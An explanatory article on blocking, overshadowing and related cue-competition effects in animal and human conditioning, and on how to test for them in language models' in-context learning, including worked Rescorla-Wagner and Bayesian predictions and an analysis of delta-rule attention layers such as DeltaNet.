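# Do blocking, overshadowing and other cue competition effects appear in how language models use context?

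## What are blocking, overshadowing and latent inhibition?

Blocking, overshadowing and latent inhibition are effects in which an animal or a person learns less about a signal than one would expect from how often the signal and its consequence occurred together. Psychologists found them in studies of classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov made famous with dogs that came to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food. The signal, here the sound, is called the cue, and the consequence, here the food, is called the outcome. A cue can be anything that comes to predict an outcome, such as a tone, a food in a puzzle about what causes an allergy, or a word. Two cues that appear together form a compound. When learning about one cue suffers because another cue predicts the same outcome, psychologists call this cue competition. Blocking and overshadowing are its best-known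 forms. Latent inhibition involves only one cue, so it is related to these effects but not strictly a case of competition.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also adjust their answers based on what has occurred together in the text they receive. The question of whether cues compete there too depends heavily on the animal and human experiments, whose results are less consistent than they appear in textbooks.

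### Kamin's experiment

Leon Kamin reported blocking in the late 1960s. He trained rats to press a bar for food, and occasionally presented a cue followed by a brief shock to the feet. Rats that had learned to fear the cue stopped pressing while it lasted. Kamin measured this fear with the suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number of presses during the cue and an equal period just before it. The ratio is 0 if the rat stopped pressing completely during the cue and 0.5 if the cue had no effect.

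One group of rats had 16 trials in which a noise (cue A) preceded the shock, then eight in which the noise and a light (cue B) came on together before the shock. A second group had only the eight compound trials. Kamin then tested both groups with the light alone. The second group nearly stopped pressing, with a ratio of about 0.05. The first group hardly reacted, with a ratio of 0.45 (Seraganian, 2022, *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*). The effect also appeared when the cues were swapped, with rats trained first on the light failing to learn about the noise.

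Both groups had seen the light before the shock eight times. Many earlier theories relied on a contiguity rule, which strengthens the association between an outcome and every cue present with it, whatever the animal already expected. Under that rule, the light should have frightened both groups equally. The result showed that pairing alone does not guarantee learning, and explaining why became a standard requirement for theories of learning.

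Blocking experiments need a more careful comparison group than Kamin used. His comparison group skipped the first phase, so by the time of the test it had received 8 shocks and the other group 24. Rats that have had more shocks may simply have grown used to them. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues prefer a comparison group that gets a third cue, C, with the outcome in the first phase and then the same AB trials. They object to another popular design, in which the comparison animals first learn that A is followed by no outcome, because those animals may then learn more than usual about B, and the groups could differ even without blocking.

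### The other effects and their designs

In overshadowing, which needs no first phase, the more noticeable of two cues trained together weakens learning about the other. Kamin demonstrated this by replacing his 80-decibel noise with one of 50 decibels. Rats could learn to fear the quiet noise when it was the only cue, but when it accompanied the light from the start, they showed almost no fear of it afterwards (a ratio of 0.45 again). Overshadowing complicates any test of blocking, because compound training by itself weakens learning about B. A weak response to B counts as blocking only if it is weaker than the response of a group that had the compound without the earlier training on A.

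In the table, an arrow means that the outcome follows the cue.

| Effect | Experimental group | Comparison group | Result at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A → outcome, then AB → outcome | C → outcome, then AB → outcome | Weaker response to B |
| Backward blocking | AB → outcome, then A → outcome | AB → outcome, then C → outcome | Weaker response to B |
| Overshadowing | AB → outcome | B → outcome, equally often | Weaker response to B |
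| Latent inhibition | B with no consequence, then B → outcome | B → outcome only | Slower learning about B |
| Extinction | A → outcome, then A with no outcome | A → outcome, then a pause of equal length | Weaker response to A |
| Context renewal | A → outcome in one place, A with no outcome in another, test in the first | Same training, test in the second place | Stronger response to A |

Backward blocking is surprising because the response to B falls even though B is absent from the second phase, as if the animal or person had reinterpreted the earlier trials. Psychologists call this retrospective revaluation.

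Latent inhibition appears in species from honeybees to humans. It depends on context. Most of the effect disappears if the cue first appears without consequence in one place and training then happens in another. Extinction also depends on context. A rat that learned to fear a tone in one box and stopped fearing it in another will often fear it again when returned to the first. This effect, called renewal, shows that the original learning survived extinction. Blocking may also depend partly on context. *Blocking Is Not ‘Pure’ Cue Competition* reports two rat experiments with renewal-like effects in both forward and backward blocking, and concludes that interference between memories of the two training phases contributes to blocking.

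### Why would an animal or a person not learn about B?

Kamin proposed that learning requires surprise. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in which learning depends on prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome that all present cues together predicted. After the first phase, the noise already predicts the shock, so the error on the compound trials is close to zero and the light gains almost no associative strength. The formula also predicts overshadowing, because two cues that start with no strength share a single error. It does not predict backward blocking, because the strength of an absent cue cannot change. In *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues describe later versions that account for backward blocking by letting a remembered but absent cue lose strength.

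A second tradition, which goes back to Nicholas Mackintosh, holds that the animal learns to ignore B because B adds no information. Unlike the surprise account, this one predicts slow learning about B if it later becomes a useful signal for something new. The learner must first overcome the habit of ignoring it. In experiments where students diagnosed invented diseases from lists of symptoms, a blocked symptom was harder to connect with a new disease than a control symptom was, and familiarity alone did not account for the difference. The same was true after backward blocking. This is somewhat at odds with the argument by Nazlı and colleagues that attention cannot explain backward blocking because both cues receive equal attention in the first phase. Perhaps people withdraw attention from B later, once A has proved sufficient.

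The remaining explanation is that the learner reasons soundly from the evidence. Suppose that shrimp gives a patient a rash, and that shrimp with peanuts does too. The peanuts might cause rashes or might be harmless, since the shrimp would have caused the rash anyway. On this view, people give the blocked cue, B, a low rating because they are unsure whether it causes the outcome. Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning*. Someone who is unsure about a cue should fall back on how common the outcome is in general. In two experiments, people rated the blocked cue as a more likely cause when most cues in the task led to the outcome than when most did not. In a third, they reported their uncertainty directly. A missing mental link between B and the outcome does not easily explain why B's rating would change with the general rate.

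More than one of these accounts may be correct. Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014), in *Selectivity in associative learning*, argue that different processes can produce cue competition in different situations, and they suggest how to tell some of them apart. Extinguishing A afterwards should bring back the response to B if the learner took B in but is withholding the response, but it cannot do so if B never registered. In rats, one laboratory reported that the response recovered, while another found no recovery in a similar study.

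### How fragile are the effects?

In 2016 Maes and colleagues published 15 experiments that failed to produce blocking in mice and rats. The experiments ran in three laboratories at two universities, in Leuven and Los Angeles. Some used shock and others used food, and all used the comparison group with a third cue. The last was a preregistered, exact replication of a published experiment that had found blocking, with 60 rats and a better than 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the published size. The rats responded to A and C as expected, but the two groups did not differ in their response to B. The combined data were nearly eight times as probable without a blocking effect as with one.

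When the team added 11 blocking effects from their own earlier publications, the evidence strongly favored a real effect. But they argued that nobody knows when to expect blocking, and that unpublished failures and weak comparison groups have made it look more reliable than it is.

Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that both cues in the compound were sounds in ten of the experiments. Animals may treat two similar cues as one new blended event, so what they know about A would not carry over to the compound and would do little to block learning about B. In three more experiments, the comparison animals barely responded to B, so no reduction could have been detected. Soto attributed the remaining two failures to chance or procedure. Seraganian added that Kamin had tested the light once, whereas the Leuven team averaged over as many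 as ten tests without the outcome. Extinction during those tests would reduce the difference between the groups.

The objection about the three experiments is sound, and the Leuven team had raised it themselves. The argument about similar cues is weaker. In their rejoinder, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues noted that several published experiments that found blocking had also used two sounds, and that the probability of missing a real effect of the published size ten times in a row was below 0.01 percent. Soto acknowledged that, to his knowledge, nobody had directly tested whether similarity between the cues weakens blocking. Seraganian's point about repeated tests can be checked because the trial-by-trial data are public.

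Cue competition is also known to weaken when trials come close together. In *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021) gave rats trials only about ten seconds apart. Eight rats could start each trial by poking their noses into a port, while eight others received the same events but could not control when trials started. Only the rats that started their own trials showed blocking. But the study compared a sound that accompanied an always-rewarded light with a sound that accompanied a never-rewarded one, which is a version of the design that Maes and colleagues distrust. Part of the difference could be extra learning about the second sound.

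Overshadowing also depends on timing. In *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity*, Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023) found overshadowing in people learning to avoid an unpleasant event signalled by a sound, but a five-second gap between the sound and the event weakened it. According to studies of animals and people gathered in *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure*, such gaps can also reverse the effect, so that a second cue improves learning about the first.

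In people, cue competition seems to depend heavily on whether they are trying to learn. In 2019 Schmidt and De Houwer, in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, had volunteers press a key for the color of a word or shape on a screen. Each word or shape usually appeared in one color, but the instructions did not mention this. People still learned the pairings and responded faster to the usual color. Training words and shapes together did not reduce this benefit, so there was no overshadowing in speed. The benefit for words was 31 milliseconds after training alone and 36 after training in a compound, and for shapes it was 42 and 37. A second experiment, with more than 1,200 people, trained one kind of cue first and then both together. There was no blocking in speed or errors among people who were not instructed to learn. Those told to look for the regularities showed blocking in their errors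 and, more faintly, in their speed.

When the experimenters asked people afterwards which color had gone with which item, even the uninstructed group did slightly better on the first-trained cues (56 percent correct) than on the blocked ones (51 to 52 percent). This small blocking effect had not appeared in the fast responses. Schmidt and De Houwer suspect that people learn the pairings anyway and then discount them when they judge deliberately.

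A 2024 study by Nazlı and colleagues only partly supports the view that blocking depends on deliberate reasoning. Participants sorted pictures into electronic and non-electronic objects, unaware that one picture predicted the next. They showed no forward blocking, but they did show backward blocking when the order of the phases was reversed. Deliberate reasoning can't easily explain the backward blocking, unless some participants worked out the pairs during the task.

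### Prompts, messages and learning in context

A lack of blocking would therefore not be enough to distinguish a language model from rats or people. To test a model for blocking, researchers have to translate the experimental design into text.

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers. The weights do not change in ordinary use, but the prompt can still alter the model's behavior a great deal. For example, a model given five film reviews, each followed by an invented label, will usually label a sixth in the same way. A change in behavior caused by material in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The change does not outlast the prompt, so "learning" has a looser meaning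 here than in experiments on rats.

Kamin's design is, in principle, easy to adapt for a language model. A prompt describes several meals of shrimp, each followed by a rash, then several meals of shrimp with peanuts, also followed by a rash. The model then rates how likely peanuts alone are to cause a rash. A comparison prompt replaces the shrimp in the first group of meals with mustard. The model shows blocking if it rates peanuts lower after the first prompt than after the comparison prompt. A low rating after the first prompt alone would be weak evidence of blocking, since it could also reflect overshadowing or what the model learned about peanut allergies in training. Unlike Kamin's rats, the model still has the first phase available as text when it answers, and no design can remove that difference.

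A chatbot's prompt combines text from several sources. The developer who deploys the model in a product usually writes a system message, which might tell the model to act as an airline's assistant and discuss only bookings. The user message contains what the person types. A tool message contains what another program returned, such as search results or the contents of a file, and may include text that a stranger wrote on a web page. Software joins these messages and the model's earlier replies into one long sequence, with markers that show where each message begins. Largely because of training, the model gives a line in the system message more weight than the same line in a web page.

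"Blocked" has another meaning, unrelated to Kamin's effect, in research on practice and teaching, and studies of in-context learning have borrowed that meaning. Blocked practice groups examples by type, with all the addition problems before all the subtraction problems, while interleaved practice mixes them.

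## What would each theory of learning predict for a prompt?

A version of the allergy puzzle with exact numbers of meals shows where the theories disagree. In the blocking prompt, a patient eats food A at eight meals and then A with B at eight more, and has a reaction every time. In the control prompt, an unrelated food, C, replaces A at the first eight meals. Both prompts end with the question of how likely B alone is to cause a reaction.

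Both prompts also need some meals without a reaction, because otherwise a model could answer yes every time and never be wrong. The arithmetic below assumes that the patient also eats a harmless food, D, at eight meals, which are in the same positions in both lists.

### Counting pairings

Under a contiguity rule, a cue's strength depends only on how often it occurs with the outcome. B occurs with a reaction eight times in each prompt, so it has the same strength in both, and the rule predicts no blocking.

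A more careful count also includes how often the reaction occurs without B. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues describe such a measure in *Bayes and blickets*, called ΔP, which is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. The patient reacts at all eight meals with B and at eight of the 16 meals without it, so ΔP is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. ΔP is the same in both prompts because it doesn't depend on whether the other reactions followed A or C. To show blocking from counts, a learner would have to look only at meals that include A. In the blocking prompt, the patient reacts at all of those meals, with or without B, so B adds nothing. The control prompt has no meals with A but not B, so the comparison is impossible there.

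### The Rescorla-Wagner equation

Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, which describes a program for simulating conditioning experiments, give Rescorla and Wagner's equation in essentially this form:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of a cue, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, here 1 for a reaction and 0 for no reaction. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all cues present, so the part in brackets is the prediction error. α and β measure how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. If their product is 0.3 for every food, the strength of each food at a meal changes by 0.3 times the error. The strengths of absent foods do not change.

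At the first meal of A, nothing predicts the reaction, so the error is 1 and A gains 0.3. At the second, the error is 0.7, so A gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. The table leaves out the meals of D, which change nothing because D predicts no reaction and none occurs.

| Meal | Blocking: error | Blocking: A after | Blocking: B after | Control: error | Control: A after | Control: B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
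| 1 (A, or C in the control) | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.657 | 0 | 0.490 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.082 | 0.942 | 0 | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (A with B) | 0.058 | 0.960 | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.967 | 0.024 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| 11 | 0.009 | 0.969 | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

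B ends at about 0.03 after blocking and 0.50 in the control. With eight meals of B alone, it would have reached 0.94, and the difference between 0.94 and 0.50 is overshadowing.

The equation predicts blocking only because of the sum in the brackets. In older equations of this type, the error for B depended only on B's own strength, so B would reach 0.94 in both prompts. Engineers call the version with the shared error the delta rule, and some language models have layers that apply a form of it to the text they process.

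The effect grows with the number of meals in each phase. After one meal of A and one of A with B, B is at 0.21, compared with 0.30 in the control, a gap of 0.09. With eight meals in each phase, the gap is 0.47.

### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible explanation and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose that each food either always causes a reaction or never does, that nothing else causes one, and that the prior probability that each food is a cause is 1/2. In the blocking prompt, the meals of A alone show that A is a cause, so the compound meals provide no information about B, and the probability that B is a cause stays at 1/2.

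In the control prompt, four possibilities are equally likely at the start: both A and B are causes, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The reaction to the compound rules out the last. B is a cause in two of the remaining three, so its probability is 2/3. Under these assumptions, one meal of each kind is as informative as eight, so lengthening the list should not change the answer.

The predicted gap of 1/6 is hard to compare with the 0.47 from the Rescorla-Wagner equation, because associative strengths are not probabilities and nobody knows how either would translate into a model's rating from 0 to 100. It is safer to compare how the gap changes when the list changes.

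Making causes rarer or more common is a useful change to the prompt. If the prior probability is p, the answer for B is p in the blocking prompt and 1/(2 − p) in the control. Griffiths and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which four-year-olds learned that either two or ten of 12 objects from a box could set off a machine. Two new objects, A and B, then set it off together, and A set it off alone. Nearly all the children said that A could set off the machine. They tended to say the same of B when such objects were common, but not when they were rare. With those rates, the formulas give 0.17 in the blocking prompt and 0.55 in the control when causes are rare, and 0.83 and 0.86 when they are common. Blocking should therefore almost disappear in a prompt where most foods cause reactions. The Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts no such change, because meals of unrelated foods do not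 change the strength of B.

### Retrieving similar meals

A learner could also keep no summary and instead predict from the individual meals, giving more weight to those more like the one in question. Suppose the similarity between two meals halves for each food that one has and the other lacks. A meal of A with B differs from B alone by one food, so it gets a weight of 1/2. A meal of A, C or D alone differs by two, so it gets 1/4. The eight meals of A with B then contribute 4 in favor of a reaction, the eight meals of A or C alone contribute 2 in favor, and the eight meals of D contribute 2 against. The predicted chance of a reaction to B is 6/8, or 0.75, in both prompts.

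This seems a plausible default for a language model, since models readily copy what followed similar text earlier in the context. But it predicts no difference only if A and C are equally similar to B. If A is almonds, B is walnuts and C is milk, retrieval will give the almond meals more weight than the milk meals. This will raise the prediction for B in the blocking prompt, which could hide real blocking. A control food that resembles B more than A does would have the opposite effect and produce a difference that looks like blocking.

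### Reversing the phases

Backward blocking reverses the order of the two phases in both prompts. The table shows what each theory predicts for B in both orders. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Theory | Forward blocking | Forward control | Backward blocking | Backward control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pairings | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rescorla-Wagner, rate 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
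| Bayesian, prior 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the Rescorla-Wagner equation, A and B both reach 0.50 in the first phase. A then rises to 0.97 when it is presented alone, while B stays at 0.50 because it is absent. The order makes no difference to the Bayesian learner. The probability that B causes the reaction is 2/3 after the meals containing both A and B, and it falls back to 1/2 once A alone causes a reaction.

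Dayan and Kakade, in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, show how a learner that updates after every trial can revise the weight of an absent cue. Their learner estimates each cue's weight and tracks how its uncertainties about the weights are correlated. After a light and a sound have repeatedly come with a reward, it has good evidence about the sum of the two weights but not about how to divide it. If the light's weight is higher than estimated, the sound's must be lower. So when the light alone brings the reward, the light's weight goes up and the sound's goes down, with no further trials of the sound. In their simulation, both weights rose toward 0.5 in the first phase, and then the light's moved toward 1 and the sound's toward 0.

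The title refers to explaining away, which usually means judging one possible cause of an event less likely after learning that another was present. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measured that kind of judgment in language models. Backward blocking instead concerns whether a food can cause reactions at all.

Bayesian inference ignores order only if the learner assumes that the causes stay the same. In Dayan and Kakade's model, the true weights drift from trial to trial, so recent trials count somewhat more. *Semi-rational models of conditioning* compares several probabilistic models with different assumptions about a changing environment. A prompt's wording can influence the learner's assumption about change. Sixteen reactions in one month give little reason to think that the allergy has changed, but sixteen over ten years might suggest that it has.

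Neither theory fully accounts for how people learn. In *Cue competition effects in human causal learning* (Vogel, Glynn and Wagner, 2015), Yale students judged which foods caused allergic reactions in a fictitious Mr. X. In forward order, they rated the blocked food 22 points lower than a control food on a scale from 0 to 100. In backward order, the two ratings were nearly equal (a difference of −0.2 points). A second experiment gave the same pattern. But the students did revise their ratings of an absent food in another case. When Mr. X ate A with B and reacted, and later ate A alone and did not, ratings of B rose 26 points above the control. The Rescorla-Wagner equation does not allow this rise. The Bayesian arithmetic does, and it predicts a larger change than in backward blocking, since B would rise from 2/3 to 1 instead of falling from 2/3 to 1/2. But it does not explain why forward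 blocking was so much stronger than backward blocking. A language model that showed only forward blocking would resemble these students, so this result alone would not show that the model follows the Rescorla-Wagner equation.

### What changes when the trials stay in view?

The students had to remember the meals, and Vogel and colleagues made some of them also hold a three-digit number in mind. In that group, the rise in B after later meals of A disappeared, but blocking and the other forward effect remained. In earlier studies they cite, backward effects appeared only in people who remembered which cues had come together. This makes sense if people given a meal of A alone have to recall the earlier meal of A with B before they can reconsider B.

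A language model doesn't need such a reminder, because the compound meals are still in its prompt. It differs even more from the Rescorla-Wagner learner, which after the compound phase has associative strengths of 0.50 for A and 0.50 for B but no record that the patient ate them together.

Most language models process a prompt from left to right, so what they compute at one line can draw on earlier lines but not later ones. Because the question comes last, the model can use the whole prompt when it answers. In the backward prompt, it can compare the compound meals with the meals of A alone at that point, so it doesn't have to revise anything earlier. Backward blocking would therefore be less surprising in a language model than in a rat. Forward blocking would also be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned about B at the compound meals and discounted it only when answering.

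Still, a model may not use all of the list, even when it is available. When Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to causal puzzles, the models' judgments became harder to describe with one consistent set of causal strengths.

Prompts have one large advantage over animals. An experimenter can cut the list after any meal and ask a fresh copy of the model the question, so repeated tests cause no extinction. The experimenter can then easily trace the answer for B after every compound meal and see whether, in the control condition, it rises step by step (0.30, 0.42, 0.47), as the Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts, or jumps at the first compound meal and stays there, as it does for the Bayesian learner.

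### Designing a sound test

The first issue is the choice of names, because a model has already learned a good deal about peanuts from its training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, used invented names such as "Glimber medicine" in written lists of 20 to 100 patients. Patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, so its correct effectiveness rating was 0 on a 0–100 scale. Three models from 2024 gave average ratings of about 76, 41 and 33. Invented names did not lower the ratings. A model could therefore rate a blocked food at 40 even if it had detected no evidence that the food was a cause. Carro and colleagues also suspect that models avoid the ends of the scale, and suggest trying yes-or-no answers.

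Dettki and colleagues replaced meaningful words with random ten-character strings. Their template is useful, but it includes statements of which causes produced which effects. A blocking prompt must leave those statements out and give only the meals, or it will test reasoning from a rule instead of learning from cases.

The blocking and control prompts should have the same length, with B in the same positions and at the same distance from the question. The invented names should also have the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Each name should take each role in turn, so that one odd-sounding name can't produce the result. Vogel and colleagues rotated their foods this way and also swapped which food in a pair appeared on the left.

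The matched prompts still differ in some ways. The blocking prompt mentions A 16 times and the control only eight, so a lower answer for B might reflect the repetition of A alone. An extra control could mention A eight more times in a shopping list, where it has no bearing on the reactions. The compound meals are also closer to the question in forward prompts than in backward ones. If the model gives more weight to recent lines, B will get a higher answer in forward order for reasons unrelated to blocking, so each order needs its own control.

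The experimenter can ask the model for a rating, or can leave the last meal unfinished, with the patient having just eaten B, and measure the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as the next token. These measures do not always agree. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) builds on a finding by Hu and Levy that models' stated judgments about language diverge from their token probabilities, and diverge more as the question moves further from plain next-word prediction. The unfinished meal stays close to next-word prediction, but copying from similar meals could also drive the answer. The rating question is directly about causes, but the answer depends more on how the model understands the question. Since each measure has a weakness, it seems better to use both.

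Token probabilities also help with small effects. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), twelve models rated general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs", giving a single whole number per item. Noise in those ratings helped to hide an interaction that became clearer when they were averaged across models. Noise could also hide a gap of one sixth in the blocking puzzle. Weighting every possible rating by its probability gives a finer measure. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gets a finer measure by comparing the log-probability of "Yes" between two candidate statements. If the prompt offers a choice of answers, half the runs should list them in reverse, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) did to remove the effect of any preference for a position.

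The test also needs runs with and without written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can list the meals, note that A alone was enough and conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether B has an effect. It may also recognize the experiment, since textbooks describe blocking and invented food names do not disguise the design. Blocking in those runs would show that the model can work out the puzzle. Without written reasoning, any difference in its answers between the prompts has to come from how the model processes the list itself, which is closer to what Kamin tested in rats.

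## Do the learning rules inside sequence models produce blocking?

Whether cues compete in a prompt depends partly on how the model stores what it has read. Most language models are transformers, whose layers use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention comes in two main designs, and one version of the newer design contains the Rescorla-Wagner equation.

### Two ways to store a prompt

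In both designs, the layer computes a key, a value and a query from each token, each of which is a list of numbers. The key works like an address, and the value is the content stored under it. To retrieve content, the layer compares the current token's query with the keys. In *Understanding Transformers through the Lens of Pavlovian Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) matched these to the parts of a conditioning experiment, with the key as the cue, the value as the outcome and the query as the test trial.

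Softmax attention, the standard design, keeps the key and value of every token. It scores each stored key by its similarity to the query. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the best matches. The output is the weighted average of the values. Later text never changes a stored pair, but the memory grows with the length of the text.

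Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that this lets the layer multiply each key by its value, add the result to a single matrix and discard the token. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, so long texts take less computation to process, although softmax transformers remain much better at retrieving exact details.

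The two designs resemble two of the learners in the allergy puzzle. A softmax layer still has every meal and can retrieve similar ones. A linear layer has only the current strengths, like the Rescorla-Wagner learner, which has no record of which foods the patient ate together.

### How DeltaNet contains the Rescorla-Wagner equation

Linear layers differ in how they write to the matrix. If S is the matrix, k the key and v the value, plain linear attention follows this rule:

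S ← S + kᵀv

The term kᵀv is a grid of the products of each number in the key with each number in the value. The layer adds this full grid each time, whatever S already contains. If the same pair occurs twice, the stored value doubles.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proposed a different rule, which became known as DeltaNet:

S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

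Here kS is the value the matrix currently returns for this key, so the layer writes only the difference between the new value and the one it already predicts. The network computes a number β for each token, which sets how much of that difference to write. The motivation was storage rather than psychology, since a matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of key-value pairs before they interfere, and the layer needs a way to replace old content.

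The link to conditioning is easiest to see with two foods, A and B, and an outcome that is a single number. Let the key for A be (1, 0) and the key for B be (0, 1), so that a meal of both has the key (1, 1). The matrix S then has only two entries, the strengths V_A and V_B. For a meal of both, kS is V_A + V_B, which is the ΣV of the Rescorla-Wagner equation. The value v is λ, and the β here replaces the product of the two salience terms, written α × β earlier. Each strength therefore changes by β(λ − ΣV), which is the Rescorla-Wagner update.

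Suppose A has already reached a strength of 0.94. At the first compound meal, plain linear attention adds 1 to the strength of each cue, as a contiguity rule would. DeltaNet with β = 0.3 adds only 0.3 × 0.06, or about 0.02, to each.

The equivalence depends on the compound's key being the sum of the keys for A and B. If the network represents the compound as something new, the prediction from A does not fully carry over to it.

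Several later designs use one of these two rules, often with a decay factor that shrinks the whole matrix a little at each step.

| Layer | What it writes | Prediction error? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | The whole pair | No | The original linear transformer |
| Linear attention with decay | The whole pair, after shrinking the matrix | No | RetNet, Mamba-2, lightning attention |
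| Delta rule | The part not yet predicted | Yes | DeltaNet |
| Delta rule with decay | The part not yet predicted, after shrinking the matrix | Yes | Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention |

DeltaNet was at first too slow to train at scale because each update depends on the one before. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) largely solved this problem with an algorithm that does the work in parallel across the length of the text.

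### How much blocking should the delta rule produce?

A later version of Qiao's paper, retitled *Attention as Conditioning*, derives exact predictions from this equivalence. It measures blocking with an index equal to 1 minus the ratio of the response to B after blocking to the response to B in the control. The index is 0 if the earlier training on A made no difference and 1 if it prevented all learning about B.

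Suppose that each trial of A removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, called the rate. After n trials, the error is (1 − rate)ⁿ of what it was at the start. The compound phase then runs in the same way as in the control, except that every change is smaller by that factor. This gives a simple formula:

blocking index = 1 − (1 − rate)^trials

With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight trials of A, the index is 0.942. The allergy puzzle gives the same figure, since B reached 0.029 after blocking and 0.50 in the control. The number of compound trials cancels out, so it doesn't affect the index.

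Under plain linear attention, the strength of B equals the number of compound trials, so the index is 0. Adding decay doesn't change this, because B's strength fades equally in both conditions.

When a layer combines decay with the delta rule, the amount of blocking depends on the length of the compound phase. As the matrix shrinks, the layer loses part of what it learned about A, so the prediction error grows again and B gains strength. If the matrix keeps 98 percent of its content at each step, the index falls from 0.89 after one compound trial to 0.67 after 16. If it keeps 90 percent, the index falls from 0.71 to 0.16. A long list of compound meals could therefore hide blocking in a model with such layers.

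### Does blocking survive training?

These predictions assume that the experimenter chooses the keys and the rate. A trained network computes its own keys and rate, and could learn values that cancel the effect. Qiao therefore trained small networks with one or two attention layers and almost nothing else. Each item in a sequence contained a vector for a cue and a vector for its outcome. After four to 16 random pairs, the network received one of the cues again and had to produce the missing outcome. After training, Qiao froze the weights and gave the networks conditioning sequences of a kind that was not in the training data.

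Blocking is hard to measure in these networks because training rewarded only the direction of the output vector, not its length. Even a weak association between B and the outcome can point in the right direction, which makes B look fully learned. On this direct measure, DeltaNet had a blocking index of 0.084 and plain linear attention had one of 0.002.

The summation test avoids much of this problem by presenting B together with a competing cue, G. The outcome in the blocking experiment is U, and before the test the network also learns that G leads to a different outcome, W. The output is a mixture of U and W if the network learned that B leads to U, and closer to W alone if blocking prevented that learning.

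With four trials in each phase, one-layer DeltaNet networks scored 0.259 on this test. Plain linear attention scored 0.020, two other contiguity rules scored 0.013 and 0.011, and softmax attention scored 0.006. With two layers, the averages for DeltaNet and plain linear attention were nearly the same as with one, but the three DeltaNet networks varied a lot. The 95 percent interval for DeltaNet's advantage over plain linear attention ran from 0.03 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for one layer.

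The effect also grew with the amount of training on A, as the formula predicts. Increasing the trials of A from one to four raised DeltaNet's score by 0.087, while the scores of the contiguity and softmax networks changed by at most 0.015. Extra trials would normally push the compound phase and the test later in the sequence, so Qiao added unrelated pairs to the start of the shorter versions to keep both at the same positions.

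This is a true test of blocking, with the third-cue control that Maes and colleagues recommend for experiments on rats. It shows that the delta rule still produces blocking when a network learns its own keys and rates, even without training on conditioning experiments.

### Why is the trained effect so much smaller?

The formula's prediction can be compared with the direct measure but not with the summation score, which is on a different scale. Each layer had four parallel parts, called heads, each with its own matrix and its own rate of writing to it. At the rates in the trained DeltaNet networks, the formula predicts an average index of about 0.96 across the heads. Qiao traced the drop from 0.96 to 0.08 and found that about half the effect had already gone inside the attention layer, where the index was 0.47.

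Most of that loss came from how the network represents compounds. To keep the updates stable, DeltaNet scales every key to the same length, so the key for A with B is about (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 1). Even if A alone predicts the outcome perfectly, the compound predicts only 0.71 of it, and B gains strength from the remaining error. The learned keys for different cues also overlapped somewhat, and the compound's key was only partly a blend of the keys for A and B. The rest of the loss came from the steps after attention that rescale the output, and from the direct measure's insensitivity to weak associations.

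Soto explained failures to find blocking in rats by suggesting that animals may treat two similar cues as one new event. Qiao simulated a comparable case in the untrained delta rule by making the cues overlap and giving the compound a feature of its own. The index fell as low as 0.098 but never reached zero. In the trained networks, more similar cues lowered the summation score from 0.259 to 0.170. Similarity can therefore weaken blocking considerably in a system known to learn from a shared prediction error. This makes Soto's explanation more plausible, though it is not evidence about rats.

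Softmax attention shows no blocking for a simpler reason. When the test cue is B, the layer weights stored items by how closely they resemble B. Items with A and items with C are equally unlike B, so swapping one for the other hardly affects the result. Softmax networks don't learn worse in general. In another task, where every cue changed its outcome partway through the sequence, their accuracy was 1.000, compared with 0.964 for DeltaNet and 0.854 for plain linear attention.

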